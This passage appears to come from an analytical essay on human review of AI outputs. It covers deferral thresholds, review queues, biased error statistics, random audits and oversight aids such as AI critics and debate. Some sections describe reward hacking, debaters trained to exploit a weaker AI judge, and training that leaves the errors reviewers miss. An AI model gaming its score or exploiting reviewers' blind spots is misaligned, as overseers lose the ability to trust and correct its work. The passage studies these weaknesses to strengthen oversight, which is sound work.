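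In the earlier invented example, κ and *K* are both 2, and moving from a safer to a riskier mix of drafts raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.329. With the safer mix, a draft with a 60% chance of error would get about 52 minutes of checking and leave with an 11% chance of error. With the riskier mix, the same draft would get about 18 minutes and leave with a 33% chance of error. It would count as reviewed either way. The team isn't overloaded with either mix, since it is busy 50% of the time with the safer one and 62% with the riskier one. The threshold triples because the cost of attention triples. About half of that rise comes from reduced spare capacity, and the rest comes from longer and more uneven review and repair times.

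In the example, fewer drafts go unread when more of them are dangerous. About 25% of drafts fall below the threshold in the safer mix and about 10% in the riskier one, because the riskier mix has fewer safe-looking drafts. The higher threshold still lets more drafts through unread than the old threshold of 0.106, which only about 2% of the riskier mix would fall below. The larger effect is on the drafts that people do check. The share of all drafts, read or unread, that leave with an error rises from about 9% to about 32%. At the old threshold it would have stayed below 11%, but reviewers would have needed much more time.

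Bartolucci and Vivo have a separate result about a figure that managers often watch, the average time people spend per task. It can fall while waiting times rise. For one team with randomly timed arrivals, the standard formula for the average wait is

*W* = λE[*T*²] / (2*C*(*C* − λE[*T*]))

where λ is the arrival rate, *T* is the human time a task takes, and *C* is the team's capacity. Because the formula squares the times, a few very long tasks can outweigh a saving on the typical one.

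In their illustration, doing a task by hand takes an hour, with little variation. With an AI draft, people spend half an hour checking, but 15% of tasks come back later for repairs that take more than two hours on average. The average time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. But if a task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. AI drafts shorten the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because by then the manual team is close to its limit and any saving in average time shortens the wait a lot. A manager who didn't count the repairs would see an even larger saving per task and be unable to explain the longer queue.

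### If reviewers are often wrong

Most of these models share a weak assumption, that reviewers can get every case right. Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer sees a post's true harm. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the right answer, and Wang and Rachev describe their human service quality as "perfect and constant". Bartolucci and Vivo let errors survive a review, but in their main example a reviewer with enough time would still catch any error. Zhou and colleagues do allow expert reports to be wrong. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for mathematics about queues, but deferral deliberately sends people the cases where it is least likely to hold.

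Relaxing it changes the threshold in a simple way. If people are right with probability *g* on a given kind of case, a review improves the expected result only by the difference between *g* and the AI's own accuracy. The system should then accept when

*p* > *g* − *c*/*L*

With the earlier costs, the threshold for skipping review falls from 95% with perfect reviewers to 75% with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. An output with a 76% chance of being right should go out unread, because a $40 review would raise that chance by only four percentage points, which is worth $32.

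The clinical audits show how sensitive the whole arrangement is to *g*. The reliability of the combined system is the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases reviewed times the improvement on those cases. GPT-5.4 needed 3.2 points more than its unaided 72.8% to reach the target of 76%. With 39.2% of cases going to clinicians, they have to be about 8 points more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. If their accuracy were ten points lower than planned, the system would lose 3.9 points and end up slightly worse than the AI alone. Sonnet 5, which sends fewer cases to people, would lose 3.0 points and keep a small part of its gain. (This assumes policies that only just reach the target. The real ones had to pass a statistical test on new cases, so they probably had some margin.)

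Sending more cases to people helps only up to a point. If clinicians' advantage over the AI fell from 8 points to 4 and stayed there, the same improvement would take twice as many reviews, or 78% of all cases. The combined reliability is an average of the AI's and people's accuracy on the cases each handles, so if neither is above 80%, no division of the work will reach 85%.

None of this refutes deferral, because the rule can include an estimate of *g*, and research exists on learning to defer to imperfect experts. But *g* has to describe people's accuracy on the deferred cases, not cases in general. Measuring it requires correct answers to those cases from a better source than the reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues had reference answers for their audits, but most organisations won't have them for their hardest work.

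### When the router learns only from completed reviews

A deferral system relies on an estimate of the AI's accuracy at each score, which usually comes from the reviews the system has requested. Outputs accepted unread add nothing to this estimate, and deferred outputs add to it only after a person reaches them in the queue.

This can lock in a mistake. Suppose the first few reviews at some score find no errors. The router (the part of the system that decides which cases go to people) then rates the AI as reliable at that score and stops deferring those cases. With no further reviews, the estimate never changes. Saketos and colleagues tested a router that relied only on the average of its reviews so far, in nine combinations of model and question set. In every combination, the runs that deferred less did worse, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. On one set of maths problems, the extra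 loss compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, where one wrong answer counts as 1. The runs differed only by chance, so an organisation that had a lucky run would have had no reason to suspect the method.

Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which a review backlog keeps the more harmful kind of post out of the data. A platform receives text posts, half of which are harmful, and videos, 95% of which are, and both kinds are eligible for human review. The platform knows the odds for text but has no data on videos. Text posts stay in view 96 times as long, so the system admits many more of them to review, and reviewers always turn to the longer queue (adjusted for how fast they can review each kind). The text queue is always longer, so with near certainty no one ever reviews a video. With no data, the system's estimate for videos stays at zero, and it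 leaves them all up.

Clearing easy cases first would also bias the measured error rate. In the batch of 1,000 outputs, the error rate among completed reviews was 3.3% on the third day, when the true rate was 5.6%. A router retrained on those reviews would underestimate the AI's error rate and might send people fewer cases. The congestion models mostly leave this bias out. Saketos and colleagues assume that the order of review can depend on what the system observes but not on the unknown right answers, and Lykouris and Weng assume that posts of the same type are reviewed in order of arrival. A reviewer who puts a case aside because something about it looks wrong violates both assumptions.

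Both papers propose exploration, which means reviewing some cases partly to learn from them. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue that holds one post at a time. A post enters it only if the system can't yet determine whether posts of its type are harmful on average, and reviewers take it before any other post. In the example, this would get videos reviewed. The number of posts sent to this queue grows only with the logarithm of time, so they take up little of reviewers' time in the long run.

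Saketos and colleagues use a pessimistic router instead. At each score, it uses the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far can reasonably support, rather than the average. With no reviews, it treats the AI's accuracy as zero. In a run of 100,000 questions, their formula treats 20 correct answers out of 20 as an accuracy of only 50%, and 100 out of 100 as 87%, so a lucky start can't end the reviews early. On the medical questions with the larger model, the trusting router had an average extra cost of 2,237, against 100 for the pessimistic one. A less cautious version of the pessimistic router reduced this to 40, so too much caution also wastes expert time.

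Exploration sends some easy-looking cases back to people, which deferral was meant to avoid. It also stops for a given score once the pessimistic estimate for that score is high enough. The router then accepts every output with that score and receives no more reviews of them. That is sensible if the AI's accuracy never changes, as Saketos and colleagues assume. If the AI later gets worse at that score, in the way Wang and Rachev describe, there will be no reviews to show the decline.

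## The case for correcting the statistics with random audits

When a router stops sending some kind of output to human reviewers, the team also stops learning how often that kind is wrong. A random audit prevents this by sending a few outputs of every kind to review, regardless of the router's decision or the reviewers' opinions. People who favour audits object to estimating the AI's error rate from whichever reviews happen to be finished, but they don't much mind if a team clears its easy cases first or sees only the difficult ones. They think a modest number of randomly chosen reviews can correct the estimate.

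### Which way the published rate is wrong

Let *c* be coverage, *d* the error rate among finished reviews, and *u* the error rate among outputs still waiting. The AI's true rate is *cd* + (1 − *c*)*u*, so the published figure differs from it by

*d* − [*cd* + (1 − *c*)*u*] = (1 − *c*)(*d* − *u*)

The bias in the measured error rate equals the unreviewed share of outputs times the difference between the error rates of reviewed and unreviewed outputs. On day three of the batch of 1,000, the bias is 24.6% × (3.3% − 12.7%), or −2.3 percentage points, so a true rate of 5.6% appears as 3.3%.

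The direction of the bias depends on which outputs the team reviews first. Suppose it prioritizes risky outputs, and each day clears half of the remaining hard cases and a tenth of the remaining easy ones. After three days it has reviewed 392 outputs, 10.0% of which had errors, while 2.7% of the 608 unreviewed outputs have errors. The published error rate is then nearly twice the true one. Switching from easy-first to risk-first review would triple the team's reported error rate even if the AI had not changed.

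Reviewing more outputs in the same way narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. With 100,000 outputs in the same proportions, the day-three figure would still be 3.3%, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.2% to 3.4%.

The misleading rise in the published rate is steeper when a manager looks at each period separately. If the team takes no new work after day three and then clears the backlog, the rate goes from 3.3% in the first period to 12.7% in the second.

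*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples of this illusion from the study of populations. In one, the price of tomatoes at a market falls through the day because the best ones sell first, but an anthropologist supposes that they spoil quickly. In another, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. That could happen even if no individual's risk changed, because the people most likely to reoffend tend to do so early and so leave the group.

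The review team's speed would mislead in the same way. The team clears 42% of the waiting outputs on the first day and only 11% on the tenth. Reviewers still handle each kind of case exactly as fast as before, but the drop might make them seem to be slacking off.

### Missing verdicts in courts and clinics

Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades in other settings. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm predicts missed court dates better than judges do can check only the defendants a judge released. Those defendants aren't a random sample, because judges try to release the safer ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

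In medicine the problem goes by the name of verification bias. Doctors usually follow up a suspicious scan with a biopsy and leave patients with normal scans alone, so they rarely learn which normal scans were wrong. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
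|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan picked up 50 of the 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for only 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. So the scan appears to catch nearly all cancers but raise many false alarms.

The standard correction, due to Begg and Greenes, uses the patients who had a biopsy to represent everyone with the same scan result. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy, so each of those 40 counts as ten patients and the five cancers found among them become 50. The same method raises the 50 cancers found among patients with abnormal scans to 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the specificity is 91%. The scan therefore raises few false alarms but misses over two-fifths of cancers, the opposite of the pattern in the uncorrected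 figures.

### Weighting the finished reviews

A review team can do the same with its completed reviews. By day three it has finished 87.5% of the easy outputs and 27.1% of the hard ones. Each finished review of an easy output therefore stands for 1/0.875, or 1.14, easy outputs, and each finished review of a hard one stands for 1/0.271, or 3.69, hard outputs. On average, the finished reviews contain 14 errors in easy outputs and 10.8 in hard ones. Weighting raises these counts to 16 and 40, which add up to the correct total of 56 errors in 1,000 outputs.

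The method requires no extra reviews, but it does require a record of which outputs were hard, including those nobody has opened. It also assumes that, within each class, the finished cases are like the unfinished ones. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about medical tests. The estimated proportion of patients with a given test result who have the disease stays unbiased if doctors chose whom to verify from that result alone, but not if they also used other information about the patient.

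Reviewers routinely use information other than difficulty to choose what to review. Suppose they put aside hard outputs that look odd, so that the 54 they finish have an error rate of 10% and the 146 they leave have one of 23.7%. The average for hard outputs is still 20%, or 40 errors in 200, but weighting the 5.4 errors among the finished outputs gives an estimate of only 20. The estimate for the whole batch is then 3.6%, compared with 2.6% uncorrected and a true rate of 5.6%. Weighting closes only about a third of the gap, even though the team recorded difficulty perfectly. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations which ignore such unrecorded factors will mislead.

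Every class of case also needs some chance of review. If easy cases take up all of a team's hours, the team finishes no hard cases and has none to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement is "rarely reasonable" with selective labels, because experts agree about some cases so consistently that those cases never enter the data. For example, every judge detains certain defendants, so nobody observes what they would have done if released.

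Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected figure can depend on a handful of cases. With 54 finished hard reviews, the 95% interval around the batch's 5.6% runs from roughly 3.3% to 7.9%. If reviewers had finished only five hard cases, each would represent 40 outputs, and one more or one fewer error would change the estimate by four percentage points.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in medical studies. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about a tenth had their diagnosis verified. The test's true accuracy was 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five runs that differed only in which patients happened to be verified, the corrected accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They estimated that such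 a study is about as precise as one with 100 patients, all verified.

### Losing hard cases after people have read them

A hard case can also drop out of the statistics after review, if the reviewers couldn't agree or said they weren't sure. This is common in annotation, where people label data by hand to train or test AI systems.

Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *UrduMMLU*, built a test from exam questions in Urdu. Annotators reviewed 17,565 questions that lacked an answer key, with two annotators per question except for five questions that had only one. The pairs chose the same answer without reservation on 14,459 questions, disagreed on 1,611, flagged 1,247 as faulty and were unsure about 243. The paper reports 90.0% agreement, which excludes the flagged, unsure and single-annotator questions. Across all 17,565 questions, agreement is 82.3%.

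Dropping those questions from the test was sensible, since a faulty exam question may have no right answer. A team reviewing AI outputs is in a different position, because the AI produced the confusing outputs and someone may act on them.

An older, widely cited figure shows a bigger jump. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of chatbot answers with people's choices. It reports 66% agreement on 1,343 votes, including ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed when the answers' order was swapped. Without those cases, agreement on the remaining 859 votes is 85%. Some of the rise comes from having two options instead of three, which raises the score for random guessing from 33% to 50%. But even as a share of the possible improvement over guessing, removing these close calls raises agreement from about 49% to 70%.

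Disagreement isn't always confined to a few odd items either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change. Six people had scored how well each message described its change. Their overall agreement was 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.24 for the 45% of messages where scores differed by two points or more, 0.76 where they differed by one point, and 1.00 where everyone gave the same score. A team that set aside the contested messages would lose nearly half its data, and the remaining ratings would show high agreement.

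He and colleagues also found that studying contested items separately can exaggerate how well an AI judges compared with people. On code summaries that people rated differently, GPT-4-turbo matched the panel's middle rating much better than the raters matched each other. But when the researchers put one of the human raters in the AI's place and used the other two to pick out the contested items, that human had a lead of similar size. Agreement among the raters is low on these items partly because the items were chosen for disagreement. A review team that wants an error rate for its hard cases should therefore define "hard" by something it knows before review, such as length or type, rather than by whether reviewers disagreed.

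### Worst-case bounds

We can bound the whole batch's error rate without assuming anything about the missing verdicts. Reviewers have found about 25 errors by day three. The batch's error rate is 2.5% if all 246 waiting outputs are right and 27.1% if they are all wrong. As long as the finished reviews are correct, the true rate must lie between these figures.

The width of this range equals the unreviewed share, here 24.6 percentage points, so the bounds are nearly useless at low coverage and quite good at high coverage. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) applies the worst-case bound to labels from panels of three annotators. In 23 of its 500 cases, all three chose different answers. The main accuracy figure excludes these cases, and a second figure counts them all as errors. A model that scored 90% on the other 477 would score at least 86% on the full 500. More than half of the ties came from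 one language, so the adjustment would matter more for that language.

A weak assumption can narrow the range a lot. If a manager assumes that the backlog's error rate is at least as high as that of the finished work, the lower bound for the whole batch rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. If they also assume that no more than 30% of the backlog is wrong, the upper bound falls from 27.1% to 9.9%. These assumptions may be wrong, but other people can see them and object. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise compares algorithms with human decision-makers by giving ranges for the case where people act on unrecorded information, and single estimates only under the assumptions that weighting needs.

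Differences between reviewers can also help correct the statistics. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. The most lenient judges leave the fewest outcomes missing, so their cases are the best ones for testing an algorithm. Similarly, a review team that assigns cases at random could look at the reviewer who leaves the fewest unfinished. If that reviewer finishes 95% of their cases and finds errors in 5% of those, the error rate for all their cases is between 4.8% and 9.8%. The rest of the team's outputs should have a similar rate because the cases were assigned at random.

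### Drawing the sample when outputs arrive

A random audit addresses the missing verdicts by having reviewers judge a random sample of outputs. The simplest version gives each output the same chance of selection, say one in ten, at the moment the AI produces it. Nobody has yet seen the output, postponed it, approved it or let it expire, so those choices can't affect the sample. If reviewers finish every selected case and judge it correctly, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the AI's error rate.

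Reviewers need to finish every audited case. If they treat audited outputs like any others in the queue, they will finish about 75 of 100 by day three, and those 75 will have an average error rate of 3.3%. The audit will then reproduce the bias it was meant to remove. Audited cases need a deadline, and someone has to make sure the last few are finished.

A sample of 100 outputs is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely. It would contain between five and six errors on average. If it contains six, the 95% interval by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, which includes the biased figure of 3.3%. With 28 errors in 500 outputs, the interval is 3.9% to 8.0%, which excludes that figure. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 2,000 outputs, or about 570 hours of work at the review times assumed for the overloaded team.

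But that team could get much of the benefit without extra hours. Each day it reviews all 80 easy outputs and has time for 10 of the 20 hard ones. If it picks those 10 at random, each finished hard review represents two hard outputs. The average day's finished reviews contain 1.6 errors in easy outputs and 2 in hard ones, and doubling the second number gives 5.6 errors per 100 outputs. This is the same weighting method, but its assumption now holds by design because reviewers can't skip hard cases that look strange. They also lose the freedom to choose which hard cases to review, and some urgent ones may have to be reviewed first. Those should count separately, each representing only itself.

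### Where to spend the audit

An audit doesn't have to give every output the same chance. A team can divide outputs into groups, or strata, sample some more heavily than others, and weight the results. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews. It makes the sample from each stratum proportional to

*N* × *S*

where *N* is the number of outputs in the stratum and *S* is how much they vary. For a yes-or-no outcome with error rate *p*, *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.14 for the easy outputs and 0.40 for the hard ones. An audit of 100 should therefore take about 58 easy outputs and 42 hard ones, instead of 80 and 20. The margin of error falls from about 4.5 percentage points to 3.8.

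This gain disappears if the limit is on hours of review rather than the number of reviews. The rule then divides each stratum's share by the square root of its review time per case. If a hard case takes an hour and an easy one six minutes, the best mix is about 4.4 easy cases for each hard one, close to the four-to-one ratio in which they arrive.

A team that trusts its finished reviews can do better by sampling only the backlog. It already knows the errors in the 754 finished outputs, so only the other 246 are uncertain. A random 100 of those would estimate the error rate of the whole batch to within about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for 100 drawn from all 1,000. The backlog sample takes about 63 hours instead of 28, because most of the backlog is hard to review. But even in 28 hours, the team could review about 44 backlog outputs, which gives a margin of 2.2 points.

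*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports a stratified audit of an AI that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The labels were meant for estimating how much more remote jobs pay. The AI would have passed the usual check of reading some of the postings it labelled remote, since about 95% of those labels were right according to the text. But it had missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. The missed jobs also paid more than the ones it caught, because the AI tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and longer postings were for better-paid jobs.

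Farahat split the postings into ten groups by how likely the AI was to label similar jobs remote, then split each group by the label the AI actually gave. The audit covered 650 postings, including some with each label. Farahat used a pilot sample and Neyman's rule to decide which groups to sample more heavily. A language model and a person coded the postings without seeing the salary and settled disagreements with a written rule. After the correction, the estimated pay gap rose from about 9% to about 15%. Labelling more postings wouldn't have helped. When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, the uncorrected 95% interval missed the true value every time.

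Two parts of the design seem worth copying. One is to sample the large stratum where nothing appears to be wrong. A review team would sample approved outputs as well as those still waiting, since checking only rejected outputs can't find missed errors. The other is to hide information that could sway the auditor. In an early round, the human reader could see salaries, and the reader's "remote" labels tracked pay about three times as steeply as in the blind round. With only 200 postings, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. An auditor who can see that a colleague has approved an output might be inclined to approve it too.

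The weakest part is the reading. Before they applied the written rule, the two readers agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings. Most of their disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a hybrid job counts as remote. Reviewers surely need a written rule for judging whether an AI output is acceptable, since even this simpler question needed one.

### What a clean sample rules out

Farahat's largest group was the 28,500 postings with no remote label and no keyword suggesting remote work. The readers checked 336 of them and found no remote jobs, but that doesn't prove there are none. If a fraction *p* of the group were remote, the chance of finding none in *n* random postings would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a random sample of *n* postings contains no remote jobs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a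 result known as the rule of three. Here the limit is 0.9%, so the group could still contain up to about 250 remote jobs.

Suppose the reviewers in the batch example had found no errors in their 754 finished reviews. The rule gives a limit of 3/754, or 0.4%, for outputs like those. That limit doesn't apply to the 246 outputs still waiting, which could all be wrong. Even for finished outputs, the limit describes a mixture that was 93% easy. Only 54 were hard, so the limit for hard outputs alone is about 5.5%.

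Ruling out rare errors therefore takes a large sample. If one output in 1,000 contains a disastrous mistake, a random audit needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of including one. An organisation worried about such mistakes will probably have to search for them specifically, because random audits will mostly find ordinary ones.

A clean check of part of an output is weaker still. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks five random claims in an AI-written document. Half of such documents are sound, and the other half contain two false claims. The reviewer passes a document if all five claims are true. With *n* claims of which *f* are false, a bad document passes a check of *b* claims with probability

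*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If sound documents always pass and make up half of the total, the chance that a passed document is sound is 1/(1 + *q*).

If a document of 10 claims passes, the chance that it is sound is 82% (*q* = 0.22). For a document of 80 claims, the chance is 53% (*q* = 0.88), hardly better than before the check. Tests with claims from two fact-checking datasets matched the formula closely. To keep the chance at 80% or more, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. So long outputs need much more work for the same assurance, and a log that records each output as "reviewed" doesn't show this difference.

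An audit can also answer a narrower question with very few checks, though the result is easily mistaken for a broader answer. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, ask how many answers someone has to verify before choosing between review procedures, such as keeping an AI's original answer or replacing it with a reviewer's. Where two procedures give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only disagreements need checking. The auditor can stop once no possible results from the remaining checks could make the rejected procedure better than the chosen one by more than an agreed margin. The bounds for the batch use the same worst-case reasoning.

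In one test, two procedures disagreed on five of 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore. Checking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate. Recomputing all 48 showed that each was right on only eight. The five checks were enough to compare the procedures, but they did not show that both were wrong five times out of six.

### Waiting times

Average decision times have the same bias as error rates when they cover only finished cases. The reviews in the batch that were finished by day three took an average of 1.6 days. If the team eventually clears everything at the same speeds, the average for the whole batch will be 3.6 days.

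Survival curves, which medical researchers use to follow patients over time, avoid this by including the unfinished cases. The curve shows what share of outputs is still undecided after each length of wait. For each day of waiting, the team works out what share of the outputs undecided at the start of that day is still undecided at the end, then multiplies these daily shares together. After three days, 0.58 × 0.624 × 0.679, or 24.6%, of outputs are still undecided. An output that arrived yesterday counts toward the first day's share, even though nobody knows when it will leave the queue. The method assumes that recent arrivals are similar to older ones.

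A single curve still combines easy and hard outputs. Separate curves would show that 12.5% of easy outputs are undecided after three days, compared with 73% of hard ones. A manager could then see which outputs are mostly missing from the completed-review rate, and so where to focus an audit. The curves wouldn't show whether the hard outputs contain more errors.

### When auditors miss errors too

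Everything so far has assumed that a person who examines an output reaches the right verdict. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 95% of the errors in easy outputs but only 50% of those in hard ones, and never reject a correct output. A perfectly random audit, with every case finished on time, would then report

0.8 × 2% × 0.95 + 0.2 × 20% × 0.50 = 3.5%

The true rate is still 5.6%. A larger audit would only measure the 3.5% more precisely. The other methods suffer in the same way:

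| Method, on day three | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch 95% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Completed reviews | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Weighted completed reviews | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Random audit | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Worst-case bounds | 2.5% to 27.1% | 1.9% to 26.5% |

With these reviewers, the published rate is 3.1 percentage points too low, and the audit corrects only one point of that gap. The rest comes from errors the reviewers missed, mostly in hard outputs. The worst-case bounds contain the true rate here, but they are no longer guaranteed to, because they account only for outputs that nobody has judged, not for wrong approvals.

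Partial checks are also less useful when the reviewer misses errors. In Bańka and Chudziak's example with 10 claims, the reviewer recognises every false claim they check. If the reviewer recognised only half of them, a bad document would pass 56% of the time instead of 22%, and the chance that a passed document is sound would fall from 82% to 64%.

One remedy is to plant test items, outputs whose correct verdict the organisation knows, among the real ones. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors in hard outputs, their catch rate there is about 50%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 63%. The organisation can then divide the error rate the audit found in each class by the catch rate for that class. This raises the rate for hard outputs from 10% to 20% and the rate for easy ones from 1.9% to 2%, so the corrected total is again 5.6%. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the rate for hard outputs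 could be anywhere from about 16% to 27%, even if the audit's 10% were exact.

Some of the planted items should be correct outputs, because reviewers also reject correct outputs by mistake. If they wrongly rejected 2% of correct outputs, the error rate measured by the audit would rise by 1.9 percentage points, enough to offset most of the missed errors and make the total look about right by accident. In an example from Bui and Mai, one model reviewed another's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions and corrected 98 errors, but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones.

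Planted errors have to resemble natural ones, and reviewers mustn't be able to recognise them as planted. If they are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high and the corrected error rate too low. For routine work, an organisation can manage this by reusing old mistakes that were discovered later. This is much harder for the most difficult outputs, because the discovered mistakes are those somebody managed to notice, so test items built from them will tend to leave out the kind that reviewers miss.

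## The case for making hard cases judgeable

Planted errors tend not to include the kinds of mistakes that reviewers miss, which researchers in scalable oversight consider the main problem. They argue that reordering the queue changes when reviewers get hard cases wrong, not whether they do, and that an audit is only as reliable as the auditors' judgment, so either reviewers need help or the outputs have to become easier to check.

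The overloaded team has 18 hours a day for 28 hours of work, including 20 hard cases that take an hour each. If a tool halved the time each hard case takes, the team could just finish the day's work. If the tool instead raised the share of hard-case errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 75%, they would find one and a half times as many errors per hour spent on hard cases.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to make hard cases easier to judge rather than wait for a more accurate AI. In its model, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time leaves the same chance of error in every checked output. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, and letting one escape is as bad as losing 600 minutes, that chance is 0.85% whether the AI gets 5% or 50% of its outputs wrong. A more accurate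 AI therefore mainly saves checking time, while halving the time it takes to find an error halves the chance that one remains, to 0.42%. But the model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, which is doubtful for the hardest cases.

The AI's remaining mistakes may also become harder to catch as it improves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI agents that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If training removes errors in the same proportions, 10 obvious and 90 subtle ones remain. The AI now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18% of them. This is also adverse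 selection, but it happens before the outputs reach the queue.

### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic is a model that reads an output and lists its possible faults. A reviewer who would need an hour to find a faulty step might confirm it in a few minutes if the critic points it out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's defence of its answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. In those pairings, the judge's rate of endorsing wrong answers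 fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as it did without the critic. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did much less checking once the transcript included a critic, and took the critic's view as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing two things before using a critic: whether it is better than the judge at identifying right answers, and whether the judge will check what it says. Because they had only five pairings, they call this a well-supported hypothesis, not a law. All their judges were AI models, so we don't know whether people would behave the same way.

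A review team would naturally run that test on its finished reviews, which are mostly of easy cases. A critic could beat tired reviewers on those and be no better than them on hard cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It used AI judges to look for solutions that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test, and found that judges miss these on problems they can't solve themselves. A critic is therefore likely to find nothing wrong with the outputs where reviewers most need help, and a reviewer could easily mistake that for a sign that the outputs are good.

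The critic doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it checks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better. So a critic from another developer seems worth trying first when there is a limited set of possible answers.

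### Debate before a human judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. If exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, a judge who couldn't answer the question alone may still be able to tell who is right. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were much weaker when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as a reviewer who can see the whole output usually does.

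In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 non-experts on questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic version, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy across all participants rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, a single AI consultant argued for one of the answers, which could be the false one, and accuracy didn't improve.

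The gain is large, but random guessing would get 50%. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, which would put the 95% interval for final accuracy at about 47% to 67%. So the debate corrected many people's mistakes without making them reliable judges. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by about six points and seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by about the same amount.

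*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) looked at why human judges chose as they did. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be right more often, though the sample was small. But no style of reasoning protected judges from arguments that exploited their biases.

Developers could also use debate during training, so that fewer subtle errors reach reviewers. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model games its score instead of doing the task. They also point to work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it.

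Attaching a debate to a hard case gives the reviewer more to read. Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of 100 words, and each participant had only one debate to read. A reviewer with a hundred other outputs waiting would probably leave the ones with debates until last. The team running the queue would then measure the method's accuracy on the debates that were quickest to follow.

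### Splitting a case into checkable parts

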